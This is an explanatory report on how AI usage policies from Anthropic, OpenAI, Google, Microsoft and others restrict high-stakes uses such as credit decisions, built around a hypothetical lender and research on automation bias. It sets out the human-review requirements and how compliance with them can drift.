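# AI usage policies based on intended use, and what happens when actual use drifts

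## What usage policies restrict and how use drifts

A usage policy, often called an acceptable use policy, is a binding document in which an AI developer lists what customers may not do with its model and sets conditions on some permitted uses. Most entries are unsurprising, such as bans on malware, harassment, and sexual images of children. A smaller group covers decisions about people. For example, a hospital may use the model to help a doctor, and a bank may use it to help a loan officer, as long as the doctor and the loan officer still make the decision.

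Rules about who decides are based on intended use, which is the purpose the customer states, or the model's maker assumes, when the customer gets access. Actual use is what the customer's staff and systems do with the model's output. Drift is a gradual move of actual use away from intended use, and it can happen without any change in the software.

### Who is involved, and what binds them

The provider is the company that makes the model and sets the terms, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The operator is the customer that builds the model into its own product or workflow, such as a hospital, police force, lender or ministry. Operators often buy access through a reseller, typically a cloud company like Amazon Web Services that offers many providers' models. The end user types the request or reads the answer, and may be the operator's employee or a member of the public. The affected person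 is the one the output is about, such as a patient, suspect or loan applicant.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits inputs to the company's products, including businesses building on its models, customers who use them through cloud providers and authorized resellers, and end users of other firms' products. It does not apply to people who are only affected by how others use the models. A loan applicant, for example, has no agreement with the provider and would ordinarily have no contractual claim if the lender broke the policy. Anthropic does require the lender to tell the applicant that AI played a part in the decision, but not whose AI. Providers have also offered few ways to complain. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues scored ten major developers in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the first edition of an annual scorecard of what AI companies disclose,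 and found that none gave users a way to seek redress for harm.

A usage policy is binding because it is part of a contract. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers. Fifteen put the restrictions in their general terms of service, ten put them in a standalone document that the terms or a license incorporated by reference, and five put them in the model's license. A model card, the fact sheet that many companies publish with a model, may list "out-of-scope" uses, but it is not a contract, so those limits are not binding.

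Large customers can negotiate their own terms in contracts that are mostly private, so the public policy is not always the one in force. Anthropic reserves the right to tailor its restrictions for certain government customers. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) lets the company grant exceptions case by case, and each may apply only to the approved partner, use and conditions. Klyman also noted that a model that looks unrestricted in its public license may still be restricted by commercial contracts that only the provider and its clients have read.

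A provider's options for dealing with a breach depend on where the model runs. If it runs on the provider's own servers, the provider can cut the customer off; Anthropic lists warnings, throttling, limits, suspension and termination as possible responses. If the operator has downloaded the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and runs them on its own machines, the provider has few ways even to notice a breach. The license on those weights may also be legally weak, because it relies on copyright and it is unclear whether copyright covers a trained model at all. According to one critique that Klyman cites, a licensee has no duty to enforce the restrictions against anyone further down the chain, and the provider cannot sue those people.

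Resellers complicate enforcement because they have to apply the differing policies of every developer whose models they carry. In Klyman's data, Amazon Web Services carried models from seven developers, and Anthropic's policy agreed with each of the other six on fewer than 60 percent of the categories of prohibited use. Klyman found little evidence that resellers had built the tools to enforce all these policies. OpenAI now requires platforms to get its approval before giving third parties direct access to its models. An application that only incorporates an OpenAI model, as a lender's software might, does not need that approval.

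### Three ways to draw a line

A provider can draw a line by content, by customer or by purpose.

Content lines forbid certain outputs no matter who asks for them. They made up the bulk of the 30 policies Klyman read. Of these, 26 explicitly banned disinformation or misinformation, 26 banned harassment or abuse, and 21 banned material that harms children. The provider applies a content line by looking at the request and the response. Classifiers make mistakes and users disguise what they want, but the provider can at least see the evidence.

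Some policies restrict who may use a model, excluding a kind of organization, such as police forces or weapons makers, or everyone in a certain country. The license for Alibaba Cloud's Qwen-VL model, for example, restricted firms with more than 100 million users. A provider can check this kind of restriction before the first request arrives by identifying the customer. Anthropic says its current policy does not categorically bar any industry.

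Purpose-based restrictions let a customer use an output for one purpose but not for another. Some limit competition. Klyman found that 22 of the 30 developers barred customers either from training other models on the outputs or from building a rival service. The restrictions most relevant here allow a model to advise but not to decide. An early version came from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, which forbade customers to post the model's text automatically, "without human intervention", on any public site where more than 100 people might see it. Anthropic and OpenAI now both require human review in listed high-stakes areas, including credit.

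These rules differ in when compliance is decided. A rule about who the customer is can be checked before access begins, and a rule about content can be checked once the model has answered. Compliance with a rule about the model's role is decided only after the answer has left the provider's servers, by whether someone at the operator reads it properly, skims it, or never opens it. This is the only one of the three rules that depends on the operator's day-to-day behavior.

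Many content restrictions also have exceptions that depend on purpose. Anthropic forbids tools for breaking into computers but permits security research that the system's owner has authorized, so the same exploit code can be allowed or forbidden. A customer can show that authorization in advance, but nobody can show in advance that a loan officer will pay attention when reviewing a model's advice. An operator can break a rule that the model may advise but not decide through inattention alone, whereas training a rival model takes a deliberate project.

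### One lender, three desks

A hypothetical lender sends a model 1,000 loan applications a day. Each request contains the same instructions and an applicant's file, and each response summarizes the file and recommends approval or denial on the last line. For one applicant, the model recommends denial, and that response goes to three different desks.

At the summary desk, the lender's software removes the last line before anyone sees it. An analyst reads the summary, opens the bank statements if something looks odd, and decides. At the slow desk, an officer sees the recommended denial, checks it against the file for ten minutes, and agrees. At the fast desk, an officer sees the same recommendation and clicks "accept" after ten seconds.

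The summary desk and the slow desk are cases of assistive use, in which a person forms their own judgment and the model's output is one input to it. The fast desk is autonomous use, because the output determines the outcome even though a person formally approves it. All three would satisfy a requirement for a "human in the loop", meaning that a person approves an output before it takes effect. Only the fast desk would fail a requirement for meaningful review, meaning review by someone with the time, information, competence and authority to reach a different result. The provider can't distinguish the desks from its records, because it received the same request and returned the same text in all three cases.

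The two desks do differ in payroll costs. A thousand files at ten minutes each take about 167 hours, or an eight-hour day for 21 officers. At ten seconds each, one officer finishes in under three hours. The lender gets much of the savings it might hope for from the model only at the fast desk.

A ten-second review suggests that the analyst did not properly check the application, but it does not prove it. Ten seconds is sometimes enough, for instance when the applicant is below the legal age to borrow. The summary desk also carries risk. If the summary leaves out the applicant's second income, an analyst who trusts it will deny the loan in good faith without ever seeing a recommendation. Anthropic exempts internal summaries from its review requirement as long as they are not themselves the recommendation, so the summary desk has the lightest rules of the three.

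### How use drifts

Suppose the lender described the slow desk when it signed up, and meant it. Its use can drift from there in three ways.

The lender can remove the approval step by having an engineer change a setting, so that a recommended denial goes straight out as a letter. This is a deliberate change, and the lender's code has a dated record of it. The provider may still not see it. The change shows up in the provider's traffic if the model sends the letter by calling a tool the lender has connected to it, but not if the lender's own software reads the last line of the response and sends the letter.

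Reviewers can also keep the approval step but stop reviewing the recommendations. An officer finds the recommendations sound in the first few hundred files and checks the next few hundred less closely. A manager notices the faster pace and raises the daily target. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong, partly explains this change, and workload can account for the rest. The software, the contract and the written procedure stay the same, and the approval log looks the same unless it records how long each review took.

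Finally, the lender can use the tool for a new purpose. The team that manages existing customers hears that the summaries are good and starts using them to choose whose credit limits to cut. The personnel department tries the tool on job applicants. The provider has the best chance of noticing this kind of drift, because new purposes usually bring new requests, and résumés look different from loan files. The credit-limit team would be harder to spot if it reused the old instructions word for word. The new department may also lack the review that the original one had.

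These differences affect whether a policy can work without much enforcement. Klyman argued that it can to some extent, at least with companies, because they are averse to legal risk and most users don't want to break the rules. That is plausible when a company removes an approval step or adopts a new purpose, because someone has to propose the change and a lawyer can object. It is much less convincing when reviewers have stopped reviewing, because nobody proposes that change to a lawyer. Klyman also observed that usage policies shift responsibility and liability from the provider to the user. The provider gets that benefit even if nobody at the lender reviews the file.

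### What providers disclose about enforcement

Klyman's study describes policies as of April 2024, and several have since changed. Klyman went through each policy line by line and recorded every distinct prohibited use, finding 127 categories across the 30 developers. Anthropic had the most, with 69; Cohere and OpenAI had 46 each, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had six. The count shows how little the developers agreed, but it is a poor guide to strictness because all 30 also banned breaking the law, a single rule that prohibits many uses. It also doesn't measure how closely a person must check the output.

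Klyman found little data on enforcement. Of the 14 developers that had filed transparency reports that year, ten gave some high-level details of how they enforced their policies, eight said whether users could appeal, and seven said whether they gave reasons. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its policy on prohibited uses of generative AI.

Little had improved by the end of the next year. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Five covered usage policies: who may use the model, which uses are allowed or forbidden, how the provider enforces the rules, how often it does so, and whether the rules vary by region. All 13 companies earned the points for stating who may use the model and for what. Meta earned only those two, so it got no credit on enforcement. Only Anthropic earned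 all five. The average usage-policy score was 69 percent, up from 44 percent in the 2023 edition, but the questions and the companies had both changed, so the rise is weak evidence of improvement.

OpenAI disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024 about how it enforced its policies. In 2024 it had a published account of its automated classifiers, human reviewers, warnings, suspensions and bans. The comparable document for the model that Wan and colleagues scored in 2025 included little more than the fact that the model can refuse to generate an image when a prompt may break the rules. The number of companies submitting reports to the researchers also fell, from 14 of the 19 contacted in 2024 to seven of 23 in 2025.

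The *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, by Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on releasing AI models, covers 13 organizations. It rates progress on reporting incidents and policy violations as moderate among the leaders and limited among the rest. Providers report child sexual abuse material, but the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown. Anthropic publishes enforcement reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, but they cover only certain features of its Claude.ai chat product. They don't cover the company's programming interface, which a lender would normally build on.

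Partnership on AI also found that providers who host their own services can track how and why people use their models without compromising privacy. This should help them enforce limits on content and spot new purposes. It helps less with identifying the role a model plays, because a conversation shows what someone asked for but not what they did with the answer. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses and came first and second in the 2025 index, both disclosed that they lack information about how much their operators use their models and for what. However much they were willing to publish, neither could tell when a model played a different role in one workplace than in another.

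## How Anthropic and OpenAI define high-stakes use in their 2026 policies

Anthropic and OpenAI both rewrote their usage policies in the autumn of 2026, with Anthropic's current text taking effect on November 12 and OpenAI's on November 20. Both companies let a lender use a model on loan applications as long as a person reviews the result. Anthropic requires this review once the model makes a recommendation about someone, while OpenAI requires it when the customer automates an action that affects someone. Anthropic also gives far more detail about the reviewer.

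### Anthropic's eleven high-risk areas

Anthropic divides its policy into prohibitions that apply to every user, requirements for high-risk uses, and extra guidelines for uses such as chatbots and products for children. The high-risk requirements cover any "High-risk AI Recommendation", meaning a recommendation in one of eleven listed areas.

In three of these areas, the output is mainly advice to an individual. The legal area covers advice on a person's rights or on what to do in a particular case, and documents for them to sign or file. The medical area covers diagnosis, treatment, doses, and interpreting a person's symptoms or test results. The financial area covers personal investment recommendations and tax advice.

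The other eight concern an organization's decisions about a person. Credit covers approving or denying a loan, setting its amount, rate or limit, cutting or closing an existing credit line, and producing a credit score used in these decisions. Insurance covers pricing, claims and coverage, and housing covers applications, evictions and foreclosures. Employment ranges from screening résumés to deciding shifts, pay and discipline. The remaining four are education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits, and a single area for immigration status and the outcomes of civil and administrative cases.

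A qualified person with authority to change each recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before anyone gives it to an individual as advice or uses it to carry out a decision. The reviewer needs the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and a license if the law requires one for the work. The reviewer remains responsible for the accuracy of the result. A meaningful review requires time, information, competence and authority, but Anthropic specifies only competence and authority. Whether the policy covers time and information depends on how one reads "meaningfully", which Anthropic does not define. The lender doesn't have to give the officer a minimum number of minutes, show them the bank statements, or record what they looked at.

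Anthropic exempts internal drafting, research, summaries and analysis that relate to a high-risk recommendation but aren't the recommendation itself. It also exempts carrying out a decision that a person has already made, such as writing the denial letter after an officer has decided. A lender can also have the model apply a fixed rule or formula, as long as the model exercises no judgment about the individual.

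That last exemption can be hard to apply. For example, a lender might deny everyone whose debts exceed 40 percent of their income and use the model to work out the income. For a salaried applicant, the model only has to copy a number from a pay slip. For a taxi driver with irregular cash earnings, it has to use judgment, so the exemption presumably no longer applies, even though the lender's instructions are the same. The exemption for summaries is also hard to apply because Anthropic's definition of credit includes a "creditworthiness assessment". A summary that lists an applicant's income and debts is probably exempt, but if it also calls repayment doubtful, it is probably an assessment.

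Anthropic also waives prior review for four kinds of decision if they are wholly favorable to the person and the law allows it. These are paying an insurance claim, approving coverage for care that a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a healthcare program, and granting or continuing a public benefit. A reduced payment or an approval with conditions doesn't count as wholly favorable.

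Credit is not on that list, so an officer has to review recommended approvals as well as denials. Anthropic doesn't explain the omission, but a likely reason is that a loan is also a debt, and its amount and rate may suit the lender better than the borrower. Reviewing approvals too takes the lender much more time. If the model recommends approving 600 of 1,000 files a day, reviewing only the other 400 at ten minutes each would take about 67 hours, while reviewing all 1,000 would take about 167 hours.

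Anthropic's universal prohibitions ban using the model to "make or suggest" decisions in law enforcement or criminal justice, including decisions to investigate, charge, arrest, prosecute, sentence or release someone early. These uses fall outside the high-stakes rules, and human review can't make them acceptable because the suggestion itself breaks the ban. A judge may therefore review and adopt the model's recommended outcome in a civil case but may not ask for one in a criminal case. Police and courts may still use the model for legal research and analysis.

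### How the business-to-business exemption came and went

In *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, Rijo (2026) counts Anthropic's current policy as the fifth in a series that began in September 2023. The company's position has changed over that time.

In June 2024, Anthropic's policy listed seven high-risk categories, with loan approvals under finance. A qualified professional had to review both advice given to consumers and "decisions made about an individual". A lender using a model for loan approvals clearly fell under the rule, even if no applicant saw the model's output.

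Fourteen months later, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) stated that the requirements applied to consumer-facing outputs, not business-to-business interactions. The policy that followed in September 2025 was hard to apply to a lender. According to the copy kept by ConductAtlas (2026), a service that archives companies' terms, its opening sentence on the subject limited the requirements to "specific consumer-facing use cases". But the review clause, quoted in ConductAtlas' *High-Risk Use Case Operator Safeguard Requirements*, still covered "subjective decision-making directly affecting individuals or consumers".

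A recommendation on a loan officer's internal screen is not consumer-facing, but the resulting decision directly affects the applicant. A lawyer could have defended the view that this use required review or the view that it didn't, and the lender had an obvious reason to prefer the second. The disclosure duty was narrower and applied only if model outputs went directly to individuals, so a lender that rejected an applicant because of an internal recommendation didn't have to mention the AI.

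Under the 2026 policy, the requirements apply to anyone who uses Anthropic's products to make a high-risk recommendation, so they now cover the lender. The person who is the subject of the resulting decision must also be told that AI was used. Part of the business exemption remains in a different form. A software firm that sells credit recommendations to lenders can apparently pass them on without review, because an officer at the lender can still review them before acting. Operations that don't advise or decide about a specific individual are exempt, so loans to companies are probably exempt.

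Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules. *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article for German product teams, reports that, according to Anthropic, the duties stay the same and the new text only specifies when they apply. This description is fair for a company that gives medical advice to patients, which had to arrange review under every version since 2024. It is less convincing for a lender that took the August 2025 announcement literally, because that lender would have had to add a review step and a notice to applicants in November 2026.

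Cornelißen also points out that once a rule is explicit, a product team's customers or lawyers can hold the team to it. They can do this even if Anthropic never detects a breach.

### OpenAI's ban on automating high-stakes actions

OpenAI addresses high-stakes use in a single entry on its list of prohibited uses, which bars customers from using its services for "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". OpenAI says an action can be any step, such as making a decision, making a payment or filing a form, that materially affects someone's rights, safety, access to essential services or similar interests. Its examples of sensitive areas overlap heavily with Anthropic's, including credit, insurance, housing, employment, medicine and migration. They also include critical infrastructure and the safety components of products.

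OpenAI's October 2025 policy barred the automation of "high-stakes decisions" and listed the areas without further explanation. The new wording matters most for agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks by operating other software. An agent might submit an asylum form with a wrong date or move money out of someone's account. Under the old wording, the operator could have argued that the agent was doing paperwork and hadn't decided anything. That argument no longer works if the step materially affects someone. OpenAI also put "such as" before the list of areas, so a use can break the rule in an area the list doesn't mention.

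OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the change as clarifying the requirements for high-stakes uses, and states that express permissions in existing agreements continue to apply, so a lender that has negotiated an exception keeps it.

OpenAI's entry leaves out most of what Anthropic specifies about the review. It does not require the reviewer to be qualified, to have authority to change the result, or to look at the case before the action takes effect. It also does not require anyone to tell the person affected. A lender that sends out denials automatically and has an officer check a 5 percent sample every Friday could argue that it has not automated the denials "without human review". The same lender would clearly breach Anthropic's text, which requires a qualified person to review each recommendation before it takes effect.

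OpenAI does require the involvement of qualified people in a separate entry on advice that needs a license. In 2025, the ban covered providing tailored legal or medical advice without "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". The 2026 version covers building or offering AI tools that give others such advice. The new wording makes it clearer that someone who asks ChatGPT about their own rash isn't breaking the rule, but a company that sells a rash-diagnosis app with no doctor involved is. "Appropriate involvement" is at least as vague as "meaningfully review", because a doctor who helped design the app might count as involved without seeing any patient's case.

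The two companies differ most on policing. OpenAI requires customers to get its approval for law enforcement use, as it already did for national security and intelligence work. It holds approved customers to its national security principles. A police force can therefore ask OpenAI for permission to do something that Anthropic's public policy forbids outright, although Anthropic can also agree to different terms with some government customers.

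### The lender under both policies

The lender probably complies with both policies at the summary desk, where the software deletes the model's recommendation and an analyst decides from the summary. Anthropic's policy exempts the summary as internal work, provided it doesn't amount to an assessment of creditworthiness. The exemption also removes the duty to disclose, because the decision does not rest on a high-risk recommendation. An applicant whose second income the model left out of the summary may never learn that a model read the file. Under OpenAI's policy, the lender has not automated the decision, because a person makes it.

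The slow lending desk, where an officer spends ten minutes checking each AI recommendation against the file, also satisfies both policies. Anthropic also requires that the officer be competent in lending and free to disagree, and that the applicant be told about the AI.

The fast desk, where an officer spends ten seconds on each file, is the difficult case. If the officer has 20 years of experience and full authority to reverse the model's decisions, the lender meets every condition that Anthropic states in checkable terms. The remaining condition is that the review be meaningful. Ten seconds is too short for that on most files, so the better reading is that the lender is in breach of Anthropic's policy. OpenAI requires only "human review", and the lender can produce a log with an officer's name beside each denial. It is reasonable to object that clicking "accept" isn't reviewing in any ordinary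 sense of the word, but OpenAI's text supports that objection less than Anthropic's does.

If an engineer removes the approval step, the lender breaks both policies and has no good defense, even for loans that are granted. Anthropic's waiver doesn't extend to credit, and OpenAI's wording covers steps that materially affect a person, for better or worse.

### Who could verify each condition

Some conditions in the two policies are much easier to check than others. The table sorts the conditions by who has the evidence.

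| Condition | Policy | Who could verify it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model made a recommendation in a high-risk area | Anthropic | The provider, from traffic | A request with an applicant's file and a response that recommends denial |
| The model did not suggest an arrest, charge or sentence | Anthropic | The provider, from traffic | The text of the response |
| The reviewer is qualified | Anthropic | Only the operator | Personnel files, licenses |
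| The reviewer has authority to change the result | Anthropic | Only the operator | Job descriptions, software permissions |
| The operator told the affected person about the AI | Anthropic | The operator, and the person who gets the letter | Copies of letters |
| A person approved the result before it took effect | Anthropic | Only the operator | Approval log |
| A person reviewed the action | OpenAI | Nobody without records | Time per file, documents opened |
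| The review was meaningful | Anthropic | Nobody without records | Time per file, documents opened, results changed |
| A person had already decided when the model carried out the decision | Anthropic | Nobody without records | Time stamps on the decision and the request |

The provider can see when a customer's use triggers a duty, but not whether the customer fulfills it. Anthropic could establish from its traffic that a customer asks for 1,000 credit recommendations a day and must therefore carry out 1,000 reviews, but it couldn't count the reviews. The ban on suggesting law enforcement decisions is easier to enforce, because a response that recommends an arrest is itself a breach. However, a detective can still ask for a neutral summary and treat whoever appears in it most often as the suspect.

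The bottom rows of the table are also a problem for the operator. A manager at the lender may honestly believe that officers read the files, but has no way to check if the software stores only a name and a click. The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change or reject, would be useful evidence, but neither policy requires the lender to calculate it.

Providers' descriptions of detection fit this pattern. Google's explanation of its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes automated systems and human reviewers that look for misuse such as dangerous content, attacks on its services, privacy violations and fraud. All of these leave signs in prompts and outputs. Until November 2022, OpenAI could also compare prompts and outputs with the applications it required customers to register. According to its changelog, OpenAI then dropped registration in favor of automated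 and manual monitoring.

Anthropic's 2026 policy gives it more freedom to act on indirect evidence. Rijo notes that the 2025 policy allowed Anthropic to suspend a customer if it learned of a violation, while the 2026 policy requires only that it suspect one. For example, a lender that requests recommendations around the clock but employs three loan officers would be suspicious based on its hours and staffing alone, but Anthropic would first have to find out how many officers it employs.

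### The rules at Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta

The other large providers have shorter clauses. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bars automated decisions that have a "material detrimental impact" on people's rights in areas such as employment, healthcare, finance and housing, unless a human supervises them. This is looser than Anthropic's rule in two ways. First, it covers only harmful decisions, so the lender could probably approve loans automatically and have its officers review only the denials. Second, supervision need not mean looking at each case, since a manager who watches a dashboard of denial rates is arguably supervising.

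An older version of Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* prohibited automated decisions in these areas, with no exception for supervised ones. Google replaced it in December 2024 and said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that the update introduced no new policies and did not change enforcement. That could be true if Google had always tolerated supervised automation, but a customer who read only the old text would not have known this. The old wording remains in Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*, which governs its open health models.

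The April 2025 version of Microsoft's code of conduct for business AI services forbids decisions or actions "without appropriate human oversight" in any application that may have a consequential impact on someone's legal or financial position, job opportunities or human rights, or may cause them injury. Microsoft included actions as well as decisions about a year and a half before OpenAI did. Customers who build autonomous systems must also give people the means to monitor them, spot anomalies and intervene. "Oversight" is at least as vague as "review", since it could mean approving every case or being able to stop the system when something goes wrong.

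Microsoft's earlier *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* said customers could not "exceed the use case(s) you identified to Microsoft" when they applied for access. A lender that had registered to use the service for loan applications would have broken this rule as soon as its personnel department tried it on résumés. The 2025 code, which replaced separate codes for different services, has no such sentence. It requires customers to build strong technical controls against misuse beyond the application's intended purpose, which leaves customers to notice drift themselves.

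As of 2025, Amazon Web Services' responsible AI policy required customers who make consequential decisions to evaluate the risks and provide appropriate human oversight. Meta's policy for its downloadable Llama 4 models did not require human review of decisions, but it prohibited unlawful discrimination in credit, housing and employment, and the unlicensed practice of a profession.

### Flexible wording and token review

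There is a good case for leaving "review" undefined. Anthropic's eleven areas cover a doctor adjusting a dose, a clerk renewing a housing benefit and a tax preparer checking a deduction, and no single review time suits them all. Review times also vary within a field, since an officer may need far longer for a self-employed applicant's file than for a salaried applicant's. A provider that wrote detailed procedures for every field would probably get many of them wrong. It would also duplicate or contradict professional rules written by people who know the work.

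Rigid rules can also waste effort. Armilla AI's *Evolving Generative AI Usage Policies Create New Uncertainties for Insurers* criticized an earlier Anthropic policy for appearing to require review of every decision. It argued that automated work usually sends only unusual or uncertain cases to a person. Armilla has a commercial interest because it sells insurance for AI risks, but it has a point about routine claims. An officer who must approve a thousand easy cases has less attention left for the hard ones. Anthropic's 2026 waiver for favorable decisions addresses part of the complaint by letting an insurer pay a claim without prior review, but the insurer still can't deny a claim without that review, even when the model's confidence is high.

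The operator is the first to interpret flexible wording, and often the only one. Neither policy rules out counting a ten-second look as review, so a manager who wants to count it can. A conscientious lender that pays for 21 officers then competes with one that pays for a single officer, and both can tell the provider that a person reviews every file. Vague terms also put honest customers at risk, because a provider that acts on suspicion can suspend a lender for falling short of a standard the provider never stated.

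Anthropic sets precise conditions for cases where a model controls hardware that could injure someone and no person approves each action. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state if the connection drops, and a controller independent of the model must enforce limits such as speed, force or dose. An inspector could test these conditions in an afternoon, for example by pressing the stop button and unplugging the network cable. The same rule fits a forklift, an oven and an infusion pump because Anthropic specifies what the operator must be able to demonstrate and leaves the numerical limits to the people who build the equipment.

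Reviewing a loan file is harder to test than a stop button, but the same approach would partly apply. The variety of trades is a reason not to prescribe ten minutes per file, but it is a much weaker argument against requiring the lender to record how long its officers took, what they opened and how often they disagreed with the model.

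## What experiments show about human review of AI recommendations

The usage policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all depend on people to catch a model's mistakes in high-stakes decisions. Legislators increasingly depend on human review too, and *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes it as quickly becoming the default safeguard in US policy on government AI. Researchers can test this safeguard by showing people some wrong recommendations and counting how many they accept.

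### What reviewers do when the model is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right rating about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced group chose the right rating 19.8 percent of the time and the very experienced group 45.5 percent.

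Wrong advice from a language model also misleads doctors. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the other group, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the adjusted gap on the other three was about 28 points.

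Both experiments compared people who had bad advice with people who had good advice. Good advice helps, so the gap overstates how much worse people do with bad advice than with none. The AI's error rates were also much higher than a customer would accept from a real product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the mammography figures don't carry over directly to practice, partly because the AI system was simulated.

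In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each, first unaided and then after seeing a language model's answer with citations to medical sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

In 48 of these decisions, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they judged that no citation supported the model's answer, but in only eight of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The researchers didn't assign citation support at random, so the model's wrong answers may have been more plausible in some of those 23 decisions. Still, the physicians had looked at the sources, as careful reviewers should, and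 they usually gave up the right answer when they thought a source supported the model's.

Some reviewers resist AI errors much better than others. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and only 12 readings met the strict definition of harm from adopting its errors. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment with nine people reading brain scans, in which experience also protected readers. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only seven of 30 when the AI raised a false alarm. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable in both cases.

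A model can improve decisions on average even if its reviewers catch none of its errors. If it is wrong in 2 percent of cases and the reviewers accept every recommendation, 98 percent of the decisions are still right. That may be a good reason to use the model, but the policies require review to catch the 2 percent that are wrong.

### How review decays

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most empirical research on oversight uses artificial tasks and indirect measures. People may review AI recommendations better or worse in their ordinary work. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, a classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. This is evidence that the physicians didn't copy the chatbot's output wholesale, though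 it doesn't show how they would have handled a wrong assessment. Review could be worse in ordinary work because a loan officer may review the same model's recommendations for years, while an experiment often lasts an hour or two.

Reviewers learn to trust a model that is mostly right. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same face. After a round in which the AI was always right, participants relied on it more and made more mistakes when it was later wrong.

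*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 real-world reviews of code written by AI agents, made over seven months by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed such code. Between the earliest and latest tenths of their reviews, the share of submissions they approved rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent, the share in which they asked for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent, and they wrote 22 percent fewer comments per review. Approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell over the period.

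Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload fits these figures best, but they did not measure code quality directly. The agents received updates during the period, and better code would get more approvals and fewer comments even from a careful reviewer. But approvals rose much more with a reviewer's own experience than with the calendar date, which is hard to explain by better code alone.

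Workload limits how much a reviewer can check. Suppose a lender's model recommends 400 denials a day and one officer reviews them all. In an eight-hour day without breaks, the officer has 72 seconds per file. At ten minutes per file, the officer could check only 48 files, or 12 percent. An officer who gave most files 30 seconds could spend ten minutes on just 29, and would have to choose those 29 after an equally brief look.

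According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks under cognitive load. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, says that human overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule (quoted in Hindi, 2025, *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*).

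Disagreeing is usually more work for the reviewer than agreeing. An officer who agrees can close the file with one click. If an override requires a written reason that takes five minutes, the officer could have handled four other files in that time.

Fear of blame can also give doctors a reason to follow AI advice that seems doubtful. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, showed 2,000 US adults one of four scenarios in which a physician accepted or rejected an AI system's treatment recommendation and the patient came to harm. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, summarize the US experimental evidence as showing that lay jurors are more likely to hold physicians liable when they reject AI recommendations.

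### Green's argument against relying on oversight

If reviewers work under these pressures, a rule that requires review may reassure people without protecting them, as Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), a survey of 41 policies. In Green's view, the evidence suggests that people can't provide the oversight that the policies require, so the policies legitimize faulty algorithms without fixing them.

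The power to override doesn't solve this problem, because reviewers still have to know which outputs to override, and they may choose badly. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which people used an algorithm's predictions of whether defendants would reoffend. Participants followed the algorithm more when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. An override in that setting could add the reviewer's prejudice to the algorithm's errors.

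Green also argues that oversight rules shift blame to frontline staff. At the lender, for example, the officer who clicked "accept" on a wrong denial is easier to blame than the manager who set the daily target or the company that sold the model. Green would instead require a government agency to justify using an algorithm before adopting it, including with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public would review that justification.

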